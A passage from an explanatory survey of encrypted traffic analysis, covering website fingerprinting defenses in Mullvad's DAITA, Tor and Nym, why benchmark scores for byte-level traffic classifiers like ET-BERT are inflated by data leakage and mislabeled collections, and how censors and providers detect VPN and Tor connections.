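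The operator can limit the share of packets that are dummies and the share of time that a machine blocks traffic. If at most half of the packets can be dummies, the constant-rate machine can't fill a long pause, so the pause becomes visible. Raising the limits strengthens the same defense but allows more dummy traffic and delay. RegulaTor is awkward to build from such machines, and Surakav, which generates its sending patterns with a neural network, can't be built from them.

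### A different defense for every connection

*Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*, by Pulls and three colleagues, describes a way to generate large numbers of random machines instead of designing one good machine by hand. A program chooses each machine's states, probabilities and waiting times at random and discards machines that could get stuck. It then simulates the rest on typically 10 to 30 recorded page loads and keeps those whose average bandwidth and delay fall within a chosen range. This check doesn't measure how well a single machine protects users; the researchers rely on the variety of the whole collection.

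Combining machines produces far more defenses than the search itself. With 1,000 machines for each end of the connection, and between one and five in use at each end, there are about 8.3 trillion possible choices per end, so

number of defenses ≈ (8.3 × 10¹²)² ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵.

Each connection uses one of these defenses at random. An attacker can't train on the exact defense the target will use, but can generate other defenses in the same way and train on those.

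Pulls and colleagues tested this with simulated defenses in a closed world of 95 sites, with ten pages per site and 20 loads of each page. They used Deep Fingerprinting, Robust Fingerprinting and three versions of Laserbeak as attacks. The simplest Laserbeak version, DF-multi, is the Deep Fingerprinting network with Laserbeak's richer inputs and improved training. They first trained each attack for its standard 30 passes through the data. In a second test, they applied a new random defense to every trace each time the attack used it, and continued training until accuracy stopped improving. The table shows accuracy in percent after standard training and then after extended training.

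| Attack | No defense | Padding only | Padding and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 89.0 → 92.7 | 39.7 → 71.1 | 10.2 → 29.2 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 90.1 → 94.7 | 46.6 → 67.0 | 14.7 → 24.3 |
| DF-multi | 93.5 → 95.8 | 62.3 → 90.9 | 21.8 → 69.6 |
| Laserbeak without attention | 96.2 → 97.1 | 74.2 → 92.4 | 26.0 → 78.3 |
| Laserbeak | 96.4 → 96.5 | 75.2 → 93.5 | 25.2 → 71.8 |

The padding-only version increased bandwidth by 59 percent and added no delay. The version that also delays packets increased bandwidth by 98 percent and time by 68 percent. These figures assume unlimited network capacity. In a simulation with a bottleneck, dummy packets held up real ones, and even the padding-only version increased trace duration by 44 percent.

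With extended training, Laserbeak recognized pages behind the padding-only version almost as well as undefended pages. A unique defense for each connection therefore gives little protection if all the defenses only add packets, because a classifier can learn what they have in common. FRONT gave slightly less protection than the padding-only version. Extended training also made the attack more versatile. After training on padding-only ephemeral defenses, Laserbeak identified 93 percent of page loads protected by Interspace, another randomized defense, which was not in its training data.

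Adding delay noticeably strengthened the defenses, but the random machines were no better than the best hand-designed defenses on this collection. After extended training, the strongest attack on RegulaTor reached 77.7 percent, about the same as on the random machines, although RegulaTor added only 8 percent to time. Tamaraw limited the strongest attack to 44.8 percent, with overheads of 129 percent for bandwidth and 73 percent for time. The attack still did much better than the 25.3 percent that Khajavi and Wang list as the best earlier result against Tamaraw. Maybenot's version of Tamaraw can't detect the end of a page load and stops only after a period without real packets, so the length of the trace still reveals something about the page.

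The random machines did protect unfamiliar traffic better. When the researchers tested all the defenses on another collection, of 100 front pages, without adjusting them, the most accurate attack after standard training reached 56.2 percent against the random machines with delay and 94.0 percent against RegulaTor. RegulaTor's settings depend on the typical shape of the traffic, which a VPN provider can't know in advance.

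### DAITA in Mullvad's VPN

Mullvad calls its version DAITA, for Defense Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis. It developed the feature with Tobias Pulls at Karlstad University, which announced it in May 2024 in *Cybersecurity researcher have developed new protection against AI analysis*. According to Mullvad's *Introducing Defense against AI-guided Traffic Analysis (DAITA)*, DAITA makes all packets the same size, sends dummy packets at unpredictable times, and adds more cover traffic in both directions when the user is active. The first release was a test version for Windows.

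In that release, every user's app inserted dummy packets by the same rules, so a determined attacker could have trained a model on them. TechRadar's *Mullvad VPN promises to be even better at protecting you against AI* dates version 2 to March 2025. This version assigns each connection one of thousands of configurations at random. According to Mullvad's *DAITA version 2 now available on all platforms*, it also needs only about half as many dummy packets for the same protection. It runs on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS, and users have to turn it on themselves. Pulls and colleagues report thousands of daily users and say the number is growing.

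CyberInsider's *Mullvad's DAITA v2 brings stronger resistance to AI-enhanced VPN traffic analysis* reports that internal tests found no loss of protection against attacks such as Deep Fingerprinting and Robust Fingerprinting. Both attacks were much weaker than Laserbeak in the simulations. Mullvad describes padding and dummy packets in version 2 but no delays, so the padding-only results are probably the closest guide to how well it works. The guide is rough because Mullvad also pads every packet to full size and tunes its defenses for live use.

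Henriksson and Liman (2026) tested the live service in *Evaluating VPN Defenses Against Video Fingerprinting*, a master's thesis with advisers from Mullvad and Karlstad. They streamed videos from the Swedish broadcaster SVT and used an attack that matches bursts of traffic with a database of known videos. The attack identified 93 of 100 videos through the ordinary VPN and none with DAITA on.

In a second round, they kept one DAITA connection open throughout, so a single random configuration protected every video. The attack identified 60 of 86 videos, or 70 percent, although nobody had adapted it to DAITA. Henriksson and Liman suggest that some configurations protect much better than others. The second round also had less background noise, which may have helped the attack. It identified 99 percent of videos streamed without a VPN, up from 73 percent in the first round. If the configuration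 was the main cause, a user who gets a weak one keeps it until they reconnect.

Recordings in the second round averaged 361 megabytes with DAITA, about 48 percent more than the 244 megabytes with the ordinary VPN. The overhead varies between configurations, and CyberInsider suggests that users with a slow connection reconnect to get a different configuration. Pulls and colleagues acknowledge that DAITA may also make the VPN easier for a censor to recognize, because it changes how WireGuard traffic looks.

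Mullvad has said that version 3 will add a new type of defense. Meanwhile, it has changed the underlying software. Version 2026.3 of the app uses GotaTun, Mullvad's own WireGuard program, on all desktop systems, according to TechRadar's *Mullvad VPN’s new desktop build prioritizes speed, stability over interface changes*.

### Tor's two padding machines

Tor's framework for state machines like these, the Circuit Padding Framework, was the model for Maybenot. Tor uses two padding machines built with this framework, both for onion services. To reach an onion service, a user's Tor software builds a circuit to a directory that lists onion services, another to an *introduction point* that passes on the request, and a third to a *rendezvous point* where the user and the service meet. One machine makes introduction circuits look like directory circuits, and the other makes rendezvous circuits look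 like the general circuits that carry ordinary browsing.

The machines are meant to hide that someone is using an onion service. There are far fewer onion services than ordinary websites, so an observer who can recognize onion service circuits has a much shorter list of candidates. Neither machine succeeds. Pulls and colleagues collected 10,000 general and 10,000 rendezvous circuits from the live network. Using only the first 30 cells of each circuit, the Deep Fingerprinting and Robust Fingerprinting classifiers both distinguished the two types 99.9 percent of the time.

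The researchers then spent six days trying 356 configurations to find random machines suited to this task. Lowering the classifier's accuracy to 90 percent increased the average exchange from 15 to 80 kilobytes and delayed it by 0.9 seconds. This reduction in accuracy may be more useful than it sounds, because general circuits are much more common than rendezvous circuits. If one circuit in 20 is a rendezvous circuit and the classifier is wrong about 10 percent of each type, then out of 1,000 circuits it would flag 45 rendezvous circuits and 95 general ones. About two-thirds of its reports would be false. Tor also builds many circuits before the user needs them, which would hide some of the delay.

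Tor doesn't pad ordinary page loads to disguise which website a user visits. Conflux can make fingerprinting harder, but its purpose is speed. Pulls and Witwer say so few systems have deployed stronger defenses because padding and delay make a service slower, so the benefit has to be very clear, and because both attacks and defenses are changing quickly. Their explanation is a general one and not the Tor Project's official one, but it fits Tor's situation. Volunteers supply Tor's bandwidth, so every dummy packet competes with other users' traffic, and people in the Tor community have long questioned the attacks' laboratory results.

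Random defenses would also be harder to distribute in Tor than in a VPN. Mullvad's servers can choose the configuration because users already trust them, but a Tor user has no reason to trust a particular relay. Pulls and colleagues propose that both sides calculate the defense from a shared random number, which takes about 44 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. Each side would then know what padding to expect, making it harder for a hostile relay to use padding as a secret signal.

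### Nym: delays and cover traffic

Nym is a *mix network*, a type of anonymity network whose relays hold packets back and release them in a different order. A packet enters through a gateway, passes through three relays called mixes and leaves through another gateway. Nym chooses a new path for every packet, whereas Tor sends a whole page load through the same circuit or, with Conflux, two. The sender also picks a random delay for each mix, with an average of 50 milliseconds. The chance that a mix holds a packet for longer than t milliseconds is

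e^(−t/50),

or 37 percent for 50 milliseconds and 2 percent for 200. Later packets therefore often overtake earlier ones, which makes it hard for an observer of the whole network to match the packets entering a mix with those leaving it.

Nym also uses cover traffic. The user's program sends a packet every 20 milliseconds on average, and sends a dummy packet if no real one is waiting. It also sends a second, slower stream of dummy packets. All the dummy packets travel through the network and return to the user.

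Jollès, Wicky and colleagues (2026), in *Website fingerprinting on Nym*, measured how well Nym hides web browsing from someone on the user's Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider. Three of the five researchers work for the company behind Nym. The team loaded ten pages from each of 79 sites 20 times over the live Nym network, its own small Nym test network, and Tor, then ran the timing-based Tik-Tok attack on the traces. The last two columns give the median multiple relative to loading a page directly, without Nym or Tor.

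| Network | Closed-world F1 | Loading time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 0.94 | 3.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Nym, test network | 0.87 | 4.7 times | 4.7 times |
| Nym, live network | 0.69 | 12.9 times | 10 times |

Most of the live network's advantage over the test network came from its poor performance. About 5 percent of packets had to be resent, and distances between relays varied widely, so packets arrived out of order. The experiments used an early version of the software, and a more reliable Nym might protect users less. The test network had the opposite bias, since its six mixes were all in Germany and the United Kingdom and carried no other traffic.

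The researchers also ran an open-world test with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored page loads, and found a flaw in the widely used site list they had chosen. The monitored pages tended to load faster, so a classifier could separate the two groups partly by loading time. When the researchers chose groups with similar loading times, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.77 on Tor and from 0.87 to 0.61 on the Nym test network.

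### Why Nym's incoming traffic gives the page away

Nym's cover traffic mainly disguises what the user sends. On the other side of the network, a program called the network requester fetches the web page and, by default, forwards the data into the network as soon as it arrives. The user's dummy packets return at a fairly steady rate, so the bursts of page data stand out. A random forest trained only on the number and timing of outgoing packets identified 44 percent of page loads on the test network, compared with 65 percent on Tor. With incoming packets, it identified 72 percent on Nym and 70 percent on Tor.

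The delays at the mixes even helped the attacker. With cover traffic off, F1 rose from 0.91 without mixing delays to 0.97 with an average delay of 50 milliseconds per mix and 0.98 with 100. Requests and replies normally overlap, and small changes in network speed alter their order. Longer delays push the replies well behind the requests, so the order varies less between visits. Mixing hides which packets entering a relay correspond to those leaving it, but an observer next to the user doesn't need that information.

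Making the network requester also send at a steady rate, with one packet every 20 milliseconds on average, lowered F1 only to 0.64 and made pages take nearly 14 times as long as a direct load. The requester's dummy packets looped back to it instead of reaching the user, so they couldn't fill gaps in the traffic that the observer sees.

Jollès and colleagues therefore designed two defenses that send dummy packets to the user. In *WTF4Nym*, the user's gateway adds fake bursts that resemble page data. In *POISS-OFF*, the requester sends a steady stream of real and dummy packets until the total time is a multiple of seven seconds. The table compares simulations of both with simulated Tor defenses, on a slightly smaller set of 58 sites. Nym's figures come from the test network.

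| Network and defense | F1 | Loading time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 0.95 | 3.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Tor with FRONT | 0.65 | 3.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Tor with Tamaraw | 0.06 | 12.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Nym | 0.87 | 4.8 times | 4.5 times |
| Nym with WTF4Nym | 0.39 | 4.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Nym with POISS-OFF | 0.06 | 8.3 times | 9.1 times |

Closing the gap almost completely thus raises loading time from about 5 times to about 8 times that of a direct load and doubles the data. WTF4Nym adds no delay, and website fingerprinting against a working prototype had a similar F1 score of 0.37. But like FRONT, WTF4Nym adds random dummy packets without delaying real ones, and the Nym tests did not include the extended training that defeated FRONT. WTF4Nym also can't protect against a hostile gateway, because the gateway creates the dummy packets.

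WTF4Nym also weakened flow correlation, an attack that matches the user's connection to the website's. With Nym's default settings, the attack scored a matching pair of connections higher than a mismatched pair about 97 percent of the time, so the mixing delays alone offered little protection in this test. WTF4Nym reduced this to 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Jollès and colleagues wrote that Nym was implementing both defenses and planned to release them in the first half of 2026.

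### What each service protects and at what cost

| Service | What its padding or delay is meant to hide | From whom | Main remaining exposure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullvad with DAITA | Patterns in all traffic between the device and the VPN server | The Wi-Fi operator and internet provider | Mullvad can observe both the user's address and the sites | About 48% more data than the ordinary VPN in the video test |
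| Tor | The use of onion services | Observers of the user's circuits | Classifiers still recognize these circuits, and page loads have no padding | Little padding; pages take about 4 times as long as a direct load |
| Nym by default | Who communicates with whom | An observer of the whole network | Bursts of incoming page data | Pages took 5 times as long on the test network and 13 times on the live one |

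The accuracy figures for the three can't be ranked directly because they come from different tests. Someone mainly worried about the local network or internet provider can add DAITA to a VPN with moderate overhead, but has to trust Mullvad, whereas Tor and Nym don't require such trust in one company. For web browsing, though, Nym's default settings added more overhead than Tor with FRONT and protected less in the same closed-world test. Nym's cover traffic is better suited to messaging, where short delays matter less and there are no large bursts of incoming data to hide.

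## Classifying encrypted traffic by application, and why benchmark scores mislead

*Traffic classification* is broader than website fingerprinting, which looks for particular pages. Given an encrypted connection, a traffic classifier identifies the application behind it (such as Skype or Netflix), the service at the other end, or the type of use (such as a call or a file transfer). The user may be connecting directly or through a VPN. Published classifiers often score 98 percent or more on standard test collections, but much of that accuracy comes from peculiarities of those collections that a real network would not share.

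### Who wants to classify traffic

Network operators classify traffic to manage their networks, for example to give calls priority over downloads. They once relied on port numbers, which identify the program a packet is for, and on reading the packets' contents. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) recounts how port numbers became unreliable when applications began to share and change them, and how encryption then hid the contents. Police and intelligence services also want to classify traffic for lawful interception, and censors want to recognize VPNs and similar tools so they can block them.

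A computer infected with malware usually contacts its attacker for instructions, and most of this traffic now runs over TLS. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) collected 17,577 TLS connections from 62 recordings of attacks with Cobalt Strike, a widely abused security-testing tool. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.878 at detecting malicious connections, but a rule that calls every connection malicious scored 0.711, because 55.1 percent of the connections were malicious. Only 4.2 percent of the pairs of communicating computers were malicious, which is closer to what a security team faces, since it blocks destinations.

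### Models pre-trained on raw bytes

Many recent classifiers read the packets' bytes, including the encrypted ones. ET-BERT (2022) adapts BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During pre-training on unlabeled traffic, ET-BERT fills in hidden bytes and judges whether two packets came from the same burst. YaTC (2023) arranges a connection's packets like the rows of an image and reconstructs hidden patches. NetMamba (2024) reconstructs hidden groups of bytes with a type of network that needs less computation. After pre-training, the developers add a small classifier to each model and train it on labeled connections.

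ET-BERT and several other papers claimed that a model trained to fill in missing data can find patterns in ciphertext, which under TLS 1.3 should reveal only its length. Such patterns would be a weakness in the ciphers. A model can predict a missing word because the surrounding words narrow down the possibilities, but the bytes around a missing byte of ciphertext don't help. All 256 values are equally likely, so even the best guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

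Zongxi Liu and colleagues checked this in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* by measuring how much one byte reveals about another. Bytes of ciphertext revealed almost nothing about each other at any distance, while neighboring bytes in the readable parts of the packets, such as the handshake, revealed much more.

ET-BERT makes poor use of even these readable parts. It reads bytes in overlapping pairs, so the bytes a, b, c, d become ab, bc and cd. When pre-training hides bc, b still appears in the first pair and c in the last, so the model can restore the missing pair by copying.

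### Test collections with little encryption

These models appear to succeed on encrypted bytes because much of the data used to test them is not encrypted. Researchers often test them on ISCX-VPN, a 2016 collection of traffic from more than a dozen applications, recorded with and without a VPN. Wickramasinghe and colleagues checked this and other popular collections for encryption protocols and found that most of the connections used none.

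| Collection | Intended content | Connections without encryption |
|---|---|---|
| ISCX-VPN | Applications, with and without a VPN | 98.9% |
| USTC-TFC | Malware and ordinary applications | 94.7% |
| ISCXTor | Traffic with and without Tor | 89.3% |
| Cross-Platform | Mobile apps | 69.7% |
| CSTNET | Websites over TLS 1.3 | 0% |

The check looked for protocols such as TLS and QUIC, so it may have missed applications with their own encryption. But *Where Do Flow Labels Come From?* (Huang and Yang, 2026) found a readable application protocol in 90.9 percent of ISCX-VPN's connections, which supports the main finding. Some of the encrypted connections also used ciphers with known flaws, such as RC4. A model tested on these collections could therefore find patterns in what its developers took for ciphertext.

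Wickramasinghe and colleagues built a replacement called CipherSpectrum. It contains 120,000 connections to 40 web domains, with 1,000 per domain for each of the three main TLS 1.3 ciphers. An automated browser produced all of them, so the dataset is better suited to testing what ciphertext reveals than to predicting a classifier's accuracy on human users' traffic.

### Hiding parts of the input

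Wickramasinghe and colleagues then ran 348 experiments in which they hid or replaced parts of the traffic and retrained ET-BERT and YaTC each time. They used ten classes from CipherSpectrum and ten from CSTNET, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The table shows accuracy averaged over both collections and several ways of selecting the bytes.

| What the model received | ET-BERT | YaTC |
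|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96% | 90% |
| Everything except addresses and ports | 51% | 62% |
| Only the encrypted contents | 12% | 30% |
| Random bytes in place of the encrypted contents | 12% | 30% |
| Identical bytes in place of the encrypted contents | 12% | 39% |

Replacing the ciphertext with random bytes did not change either model's accuracy, which is strong evidence that neither had learned a pattern in the ciphertext. YaTC did better than guessing because it keeps packets separate and can use the length of their contents. Replacing the ciphertext with identical bytes made those lengths easier to detect, and YaTC's accuracy rose. ET-BERT joins the packets into one sequence, loses the boundaries between them, and did little better than guessing.

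Most of the accuracy in the first row came from addresses and ports. An address can be a legitimate clue, since a site's servers may keep the same addresses for weeks. But in a collection recorded on a few computers, an address may also identify the computer that happened to run Skype. Cherepanov and colleagues found a similar problem with ports in ISCX-VPN. On average, 87 percent of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol occurred with no other application. Some of these ports do belong to an application, but computers usually pick the source port for each new connection more or less arbitrarily.

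### How a packet's numbers give the answer away

A packet can reveal which connection it belongs to even without addresses and ports. TCP, the protocol that delivers most web traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so the receiver can put them in order. Each connection starts its numbering at a random value between 0 and about 4.3 billion.

Suppose the server's TCP sequence numbers start at 3,000,000,000 in a recorded visit to site A, and the server sends one megabyte. All its packets then have sequence numbers between 3,000,000,000 and 3,001,000,000. A researcher shuffles the packets from all connections and puts 80 percent into the training set and 10 percent into the test set. If a test packet has the number 3,000,412,000, the training set contains hundreds of packets with nearby numbers, all labeled A, so the classifier labels it A.

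This answer is almost certainly right. The range covers only about one part in 4,300 of the possible numbers, so few other connections overlap with it. Acknowledgement numbers, which count the bytes traveling the other way, and TCP timestamps distinguish connections further. But the classifier has learned nothing about site A, because the next visit will start from a different random number and the rule will be useless. Researchers call such a rule a *shortcut*, and the overlap between training and test data that makes it work is *data leakage*.

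In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) measured how much this shortcut contributes. They trained ET-BERT to identify which of the 120 websites in CSTNET a single packet belonged to. Random guessing would be right 0.8 percent of the time.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets shuffled between training and test sets | 97.4% |
| The same, without any pre-training | 97.1% |
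| Shuffled, with TCP numbers and timestamps randomized in both sets | 52.2% |
| Shuffled, with TCP numbers and timestamps randomized only in the test set | 19.5% |
| All packets of a connection kept in the same set | 28.0% |
| The same, with the pre-trained part left unchanged | 10.9% |

ET-BERT's score fell by 69 percentage points when the researchers kept all of a connection's packets in either the training set or the test set. Pre-training made almost no difference to results on the shuffled test, because training on labeled data overwrote what the model had learned. When the researchers prevented this by leaving the pre-trained part unchanged, they found little useful information in it. For 71 percent of packets, none of the five packets with the most similar representations in the model came from the same site.

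Simple methods did better. With connections kept together, a random forest using header fields the researchers selected reached an F1 score of 78.0 percent, but only 39.4 percent without IP addresses. Zhao and colleagues also built a pre-trained model, Pcap-Encoder, which learns to answer questions about packet headers and ignores the encrypted contents. It scored 63.7 percent with IP addresses and 13.0 percent without them.

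Leakage can also enter while researchers prepare the data. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues replaced each handshake fingerprint with a number showing how common it was. When they deliberately calculated these numbers from the whole collection, including the test recordings, F1 rose by 0.28, more than any real improvement they measured. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) describes how dividing the data received so far by the connection's total causes leakage in tests of early recognition, because even the first packet's value then depends on packets that have not yet arrived.

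### Tests that still share computers

Several newer studies keep each connection entirely in either the training set or the test set. *NetCoFi* (2026) reports F1 gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points over NetMamba with this kind of split. But different connections from the same computer can still end up in both sets. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, split the data so that no computer that opened a connection appears in both. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

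| Classifier | ISCX-VPN, connections divided at random | ISCX-VPN, unseen computers | USTC-TFC, connections divided at random | USTC-TFC, unseen computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |
| Simple linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |

On computers that were not in the training data, the pre-trained models lost nearly all their advantage over the linear classifier. Part of the drop may occur because the task is harder there, since a different computer can run another version of an application or use another network. A security team or a censor faces the same difficulty, because most of the computers it watches were not in its training data.

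Yu and colleagues also varied how many source addresses the training and test sets shared. Accuracy was 32 to 33 points higher with all addresses shared than with none when the classifier could see the addresses and other identifiers, and about 8 points higher when it could not. Hiding the identifiers therefore removes most, but not all, of this advantage.

Researchers often judge how much a model relies on a field by erasing the field in the test data alone. Yu and colleagues show why this can mislead. Setting IP addresses to zero only in the test data lowered the accuracy of YaTC and NetMamba on USTC-TFC by 11 to 13 points, but both models were as accurate as before when retrained with the addresses zeroed in the training data too. The models had used the addresses but could classify the traffic equally well without them, and the unfamiliar zeros had caused the drop. ET-BERT's score on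 CSTNET, however, fell from 82.4 to 4.3 percent with zeros only in the test data, and recovered only to 35.3 percent after retraining.

Zhao and colleagues have since built *ShortcutCatcher*, a tool that looks for shortcuts by comparing how a model behaves on its training data and on a separate dataset.

### Labels that don't fit the connections

A clean split doesn't help if the labels are wrong for the task. Someone who records traffic for a test collection might start Skype, capture everything the computer sends for ten minutes and label all of it "Skype". The recording will also contain DNS lookups, failed connection attempts and perhaps a software update. Huang and Yang audited the labels of 14 collections and found that six, including ISCX-VPN and USTC-TFC, labeled whole sessions this way. Six others, including CSTNET and CipherSpectrum, had separate evidence for each connection, such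 as the server name in its handshake. The remaining two reused labels from earlier sources.

They also compared what the labels recorded with what later papers used them for. The two differed in 8 of 23 combinations of collection and task. For example, CSTNET's labels are server names, but papers have described the task as recognizing applications or websites. A browser contacts many servers to load a page, so identifying one server is a different problem from identifying the site.

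Copied labels limit how accurate any classifier can be. Suppose a collection has 100 connections from Skype and 100 from Netflix, and 60 of the Skype connections and 40 of the Netflix ones are failed attempts that look exactly the same. A classifier has to give all 100 identical connections one answer. If it says "Skype", it can at best be right about all of Skype's connections and 60 percent of Netflix's, an average of 80 percent. Huang and Yang calculated this limit for whole collections with

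highest possible accuracy = (1/number of classes) × Σ over groups of (largest share of any one class in the group),

where a group contains all the connections that look identical to the classifier. Accuracy here means the average over classes, so that each counts equally. Using only the protocol, the number of packets and the lengths and directions of the first 20, the limit was between 56 and 76 percent on the public collections with copied labels and between 90 and 99.95 percent on those with separate evidence. The next table shows how the limit for the 16 applications in ISCX-VPN changes as a classifier sees more.

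| Information available | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Protocol, packet count, lengths and directions | 56.0% |
| Plus timing | 58.7% |
| Plus other header fields | 61.4% |
| Plus addresses and ports | 95.9% |
| Plus the first 64 bytes of the contents | 99.8% |

On this version of ISCX-VPN, a score of 90 percent would therefore have to come from addresses, ports or contents, and most of the contents are unencrypted. A test that excludes short connections may have a higher limit, because 87 percent of the connections with conflicting labels in Huang and Yang's own recordings had at most four packets. The last two rows overstate what a classifier could learn, because a nearly random field makes connections look unique without revealing anything about the application.

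Huang and Yang relabeled connections in CipherSpectrum to separate the effect of the labels from that of the traffic. They used the 73,373 connections to servers other than the visited site's own, such as advertising servers. When these connections were labeled by visited site, 11.4 percent looked identical to one with a different label, compared with 0.5 percent when they were labeled by their own server. The difference was just as large after adjusting for the number of labels.

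Copied labels and shortcuts usually make classifiers look better than they are, but strict labeling can lead tests to understate the threat. It keeps only connections that carry their own server name and discards others that would give a real observer clues. In 888 automated browsing sessions, only 25 percent of all connections carried their own server name, although the share was 78 percent among those that delivered any data. When Huang and Yang added information about DNS lookups and other connections close in time, accuracy in naming the server rose from 44 to 65 percent.

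### What survives cleaner tests

Naming a website from a single packet is unusually hard, and Zhao and colleagues got much better results with several packets from each connection. The next table shows accuracy when all packets from a connection are kept in the same data split and the whole model is retrained.

| Model | 120 websites, one packet | 120 websites, several packets | 16 ISCX-VPN applications, several packets |
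|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 28.0% | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| YaTC | 36.6% | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| NetMamba | 40.7% | 78.3% | 52.4% |
| TrafficFormer | 43.7% | 71.4% | 53.7% |
| netFound | 39.9% | 90.8% | 56.6% |

NetFound reads up to 72 packets of a connection, while the other models read only five. It also receives packet sizes and the intervals between packets, but no addresses or ports. Its score of 90.8 percent is good for 120 sites, and it fits the evidence from website fingerprinting that the pattern of packets identifies a site. Zhao and colleagues also reduced every class to the number of training examples in the rarest one, which probably lowered all the scores. ET-BERT improved when they trained it on the original, larger set.

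Other tests also point to the packet sequence. In *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026), an existing classifier called LEXNet was about 85 to 87 percent accurate on CipherSpectrum and 79 percent accurate on CSTNET without server names. The paper concludes that the useful information in well-encrypted website traffic is mainly in the sequence of packets, while for some malware it is in the bytes.

Readable handshake fields are the other main source, as the CSTNET experiment with shuffled packet contents showed. In the same study, Liu and colleagues found that pre-training can help when it is designed for these fields. When they changed ET-BERT's input from overlapping byte pairs to single bytes, keeping the same type of network and training schedule, the F1 score on CSTNET with addresses and ports hidden rose from 60.0 to 86.2 percent. A more elaborate version beat simple classifiers by 6 to 31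 points on four public tasks. ET-BERT's poor results are therefore evidence against its design, not against pre-training in general. However, these tests did not require the test traffic to come from computers absent from the training data, so the newer models may still benefit from some of the sharing that Yu and colleagues measured.

### VPN traffic compared with ordinary traffic

There is no reliable figure for how much a VPN lowers accuracy. In Zhao's results, models that were 71 to 91 percent accurate on 120 websites were only 52 to 60 percent accurate on 16 applications in ISCX-VPN. But that task mixes VPN traffic with ordinary traffic, and its copied labels may account for part of the difference. After Liu and colleagues removed the unencrypted connections, they had only 966 independent VPN connections, too few for the kind of test they ran on ordinary traffic. They tested single VPN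 packets instead, and found that some tasks with single packets and with Tor traffic remained difficult for their models.

Lantern reports that *TrafficMoE* (2026), another model pre-trained on raw bytes, reached higher F1 scores on VPN benchmarks, with 88.72 percent for applications and 92.61 percent for types of service. Lantern advises developers of circumvention tools to assume that censors can adapt such models to a new tool with few labeled examples. This is a sensible precaution, but the scores are weak evidence of what a censor could do today, because YaTC and NetMamba lost about 50 points on ISCX-VPN when tested on traffic from unfamiliar computers.

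A VPN should make traffic classification harder, because the tunnel mixes the packets of every application on the device. A classifier has to separate these packets by application before it can identify any one application.

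## Detecting and blocking VPN and Tor connections

An internet provider may recognize a VPN or Tor connection even if it can't tell apart the applications inside it. A government that wants to stop people from using VPNs only has to recognize the connections, so it can block them without knowing whether a user is reading a banned newspaper or checking a bank balance. *Конверт изучили, а письмо прочитать не смогли* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian guide to network inspection, warns against confusing recognizing a connection with knowing what it carries. Equipment may recognize a video call from its packet sizes and duration without seeing or hearing the call.

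### Address lists, signatures and probes

Recognizing a tunnel is often easier than recognizing a website. There are millions of websites and they change constantly, whereas a VPN program opens every connection in much the same way, whatever the user does afterward. Much of the work of detecting tunnels therefore needs no machine learning.

The simplest method is to check connections against a list of known addresses. Tor publishes the addresses of its ordinary relays because users' software needs them to build circuits, so a censor can download the list and block every address on it. In response, Tor added *bridges*, relays whose addresses it does not publish.

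Censors then turned to signatures, which are recognizable patterns in the data. In 2012, China and Ethiopia identified Tor connections by the unusual set of ciphers that Tor offered in its TLS handshake, as Wu, Sippe and colleagues recount in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023). Tor's developers responded with pluggable transports, add-ons that change how Tor traffic looks.

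Innocent traffic can also look suspicious, so the Great Firewall, China's national filtering system, also uses *active probing*. It connects to a suspected server and checks whether the server responds like a Tor relay or a proxy (a server that forwards traffic, similar to how a VPN server does). Many proxies now don't respond unless the client proves it has a secret, but the way a server closes a failed connection can still reveal what software it runs.

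### OpenVPN inside an internet provider

Commercial internet providers also have reasons to detect VPNs. In early 2021, the South African provider Rain began slowing VPN connections by more than 90 percent to enforce the limits of its data plans. In *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested how well an internet provider could recognize OpenVPN, then the most popular protocol among commercial VPN services. They ran a detection system for a week in August 2021 inside Merit, a regional US provider that serves about a million people.

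The system's filter examined the opening packets of each connection for signs of OpenVPN's handshake, such as its sequence of message types and its many acknowledgements of the same size. A second program then probed the suspected servers. The researchers used a small decision tree to set some of the filter's limits, but the finished filter only compared a few dozen numbers per connection.

To test the system, the researchers connected repeatedly to commercial VPN services from a computer inside Merit. The system identified 1,718 of 2,000 ordinary OpenVPN connections (86 percent) and 73 percent of connections through "obfuscated" services, which disguise OpenVPN and which some companies advertised as undetectable. Four of the five most popular providers offered such a service, and all four used a simple scrambling method that left the pattern of message types intact. Other providers wrapped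 OpenVPN in a second encrypted tunnel without changing the packet sizes. Many also ran disguised servers next to ordinary ones, so finding an ordinary server was a reason to suspect the one next to it.

Xue and colleagues measured false alarms using traffic from Merit's customers. About 10 million connections were long enough to examine. The filter flagged 75,850 of them, or 0.75 percent, and probing reduced these to 3,638. The researchers found further evidence of a VPN for 3,245, most of which came from a single smart locker that contacted its manufacturer's network every four minutes. Even if the other 393 were all errors, the false-positive rate would be 0.0039 percent.

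Earlier machine learning classifiers had false-positive rates of 1.4 to 5.5 percent, although most of that work used the flawed ISCX-VPN dataset. The low error rate at Merit depended heavily on probing, a second check that a classifier that only watches traffic doesn't have. The filter alone flagged almost 200 times as many connections as remained unexplained at the end.

### Three kinds of disguise

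Developers of circumvention tools have tried to make tunnels look random or like a common protocol, or to send them through a service that a government can't easily block.

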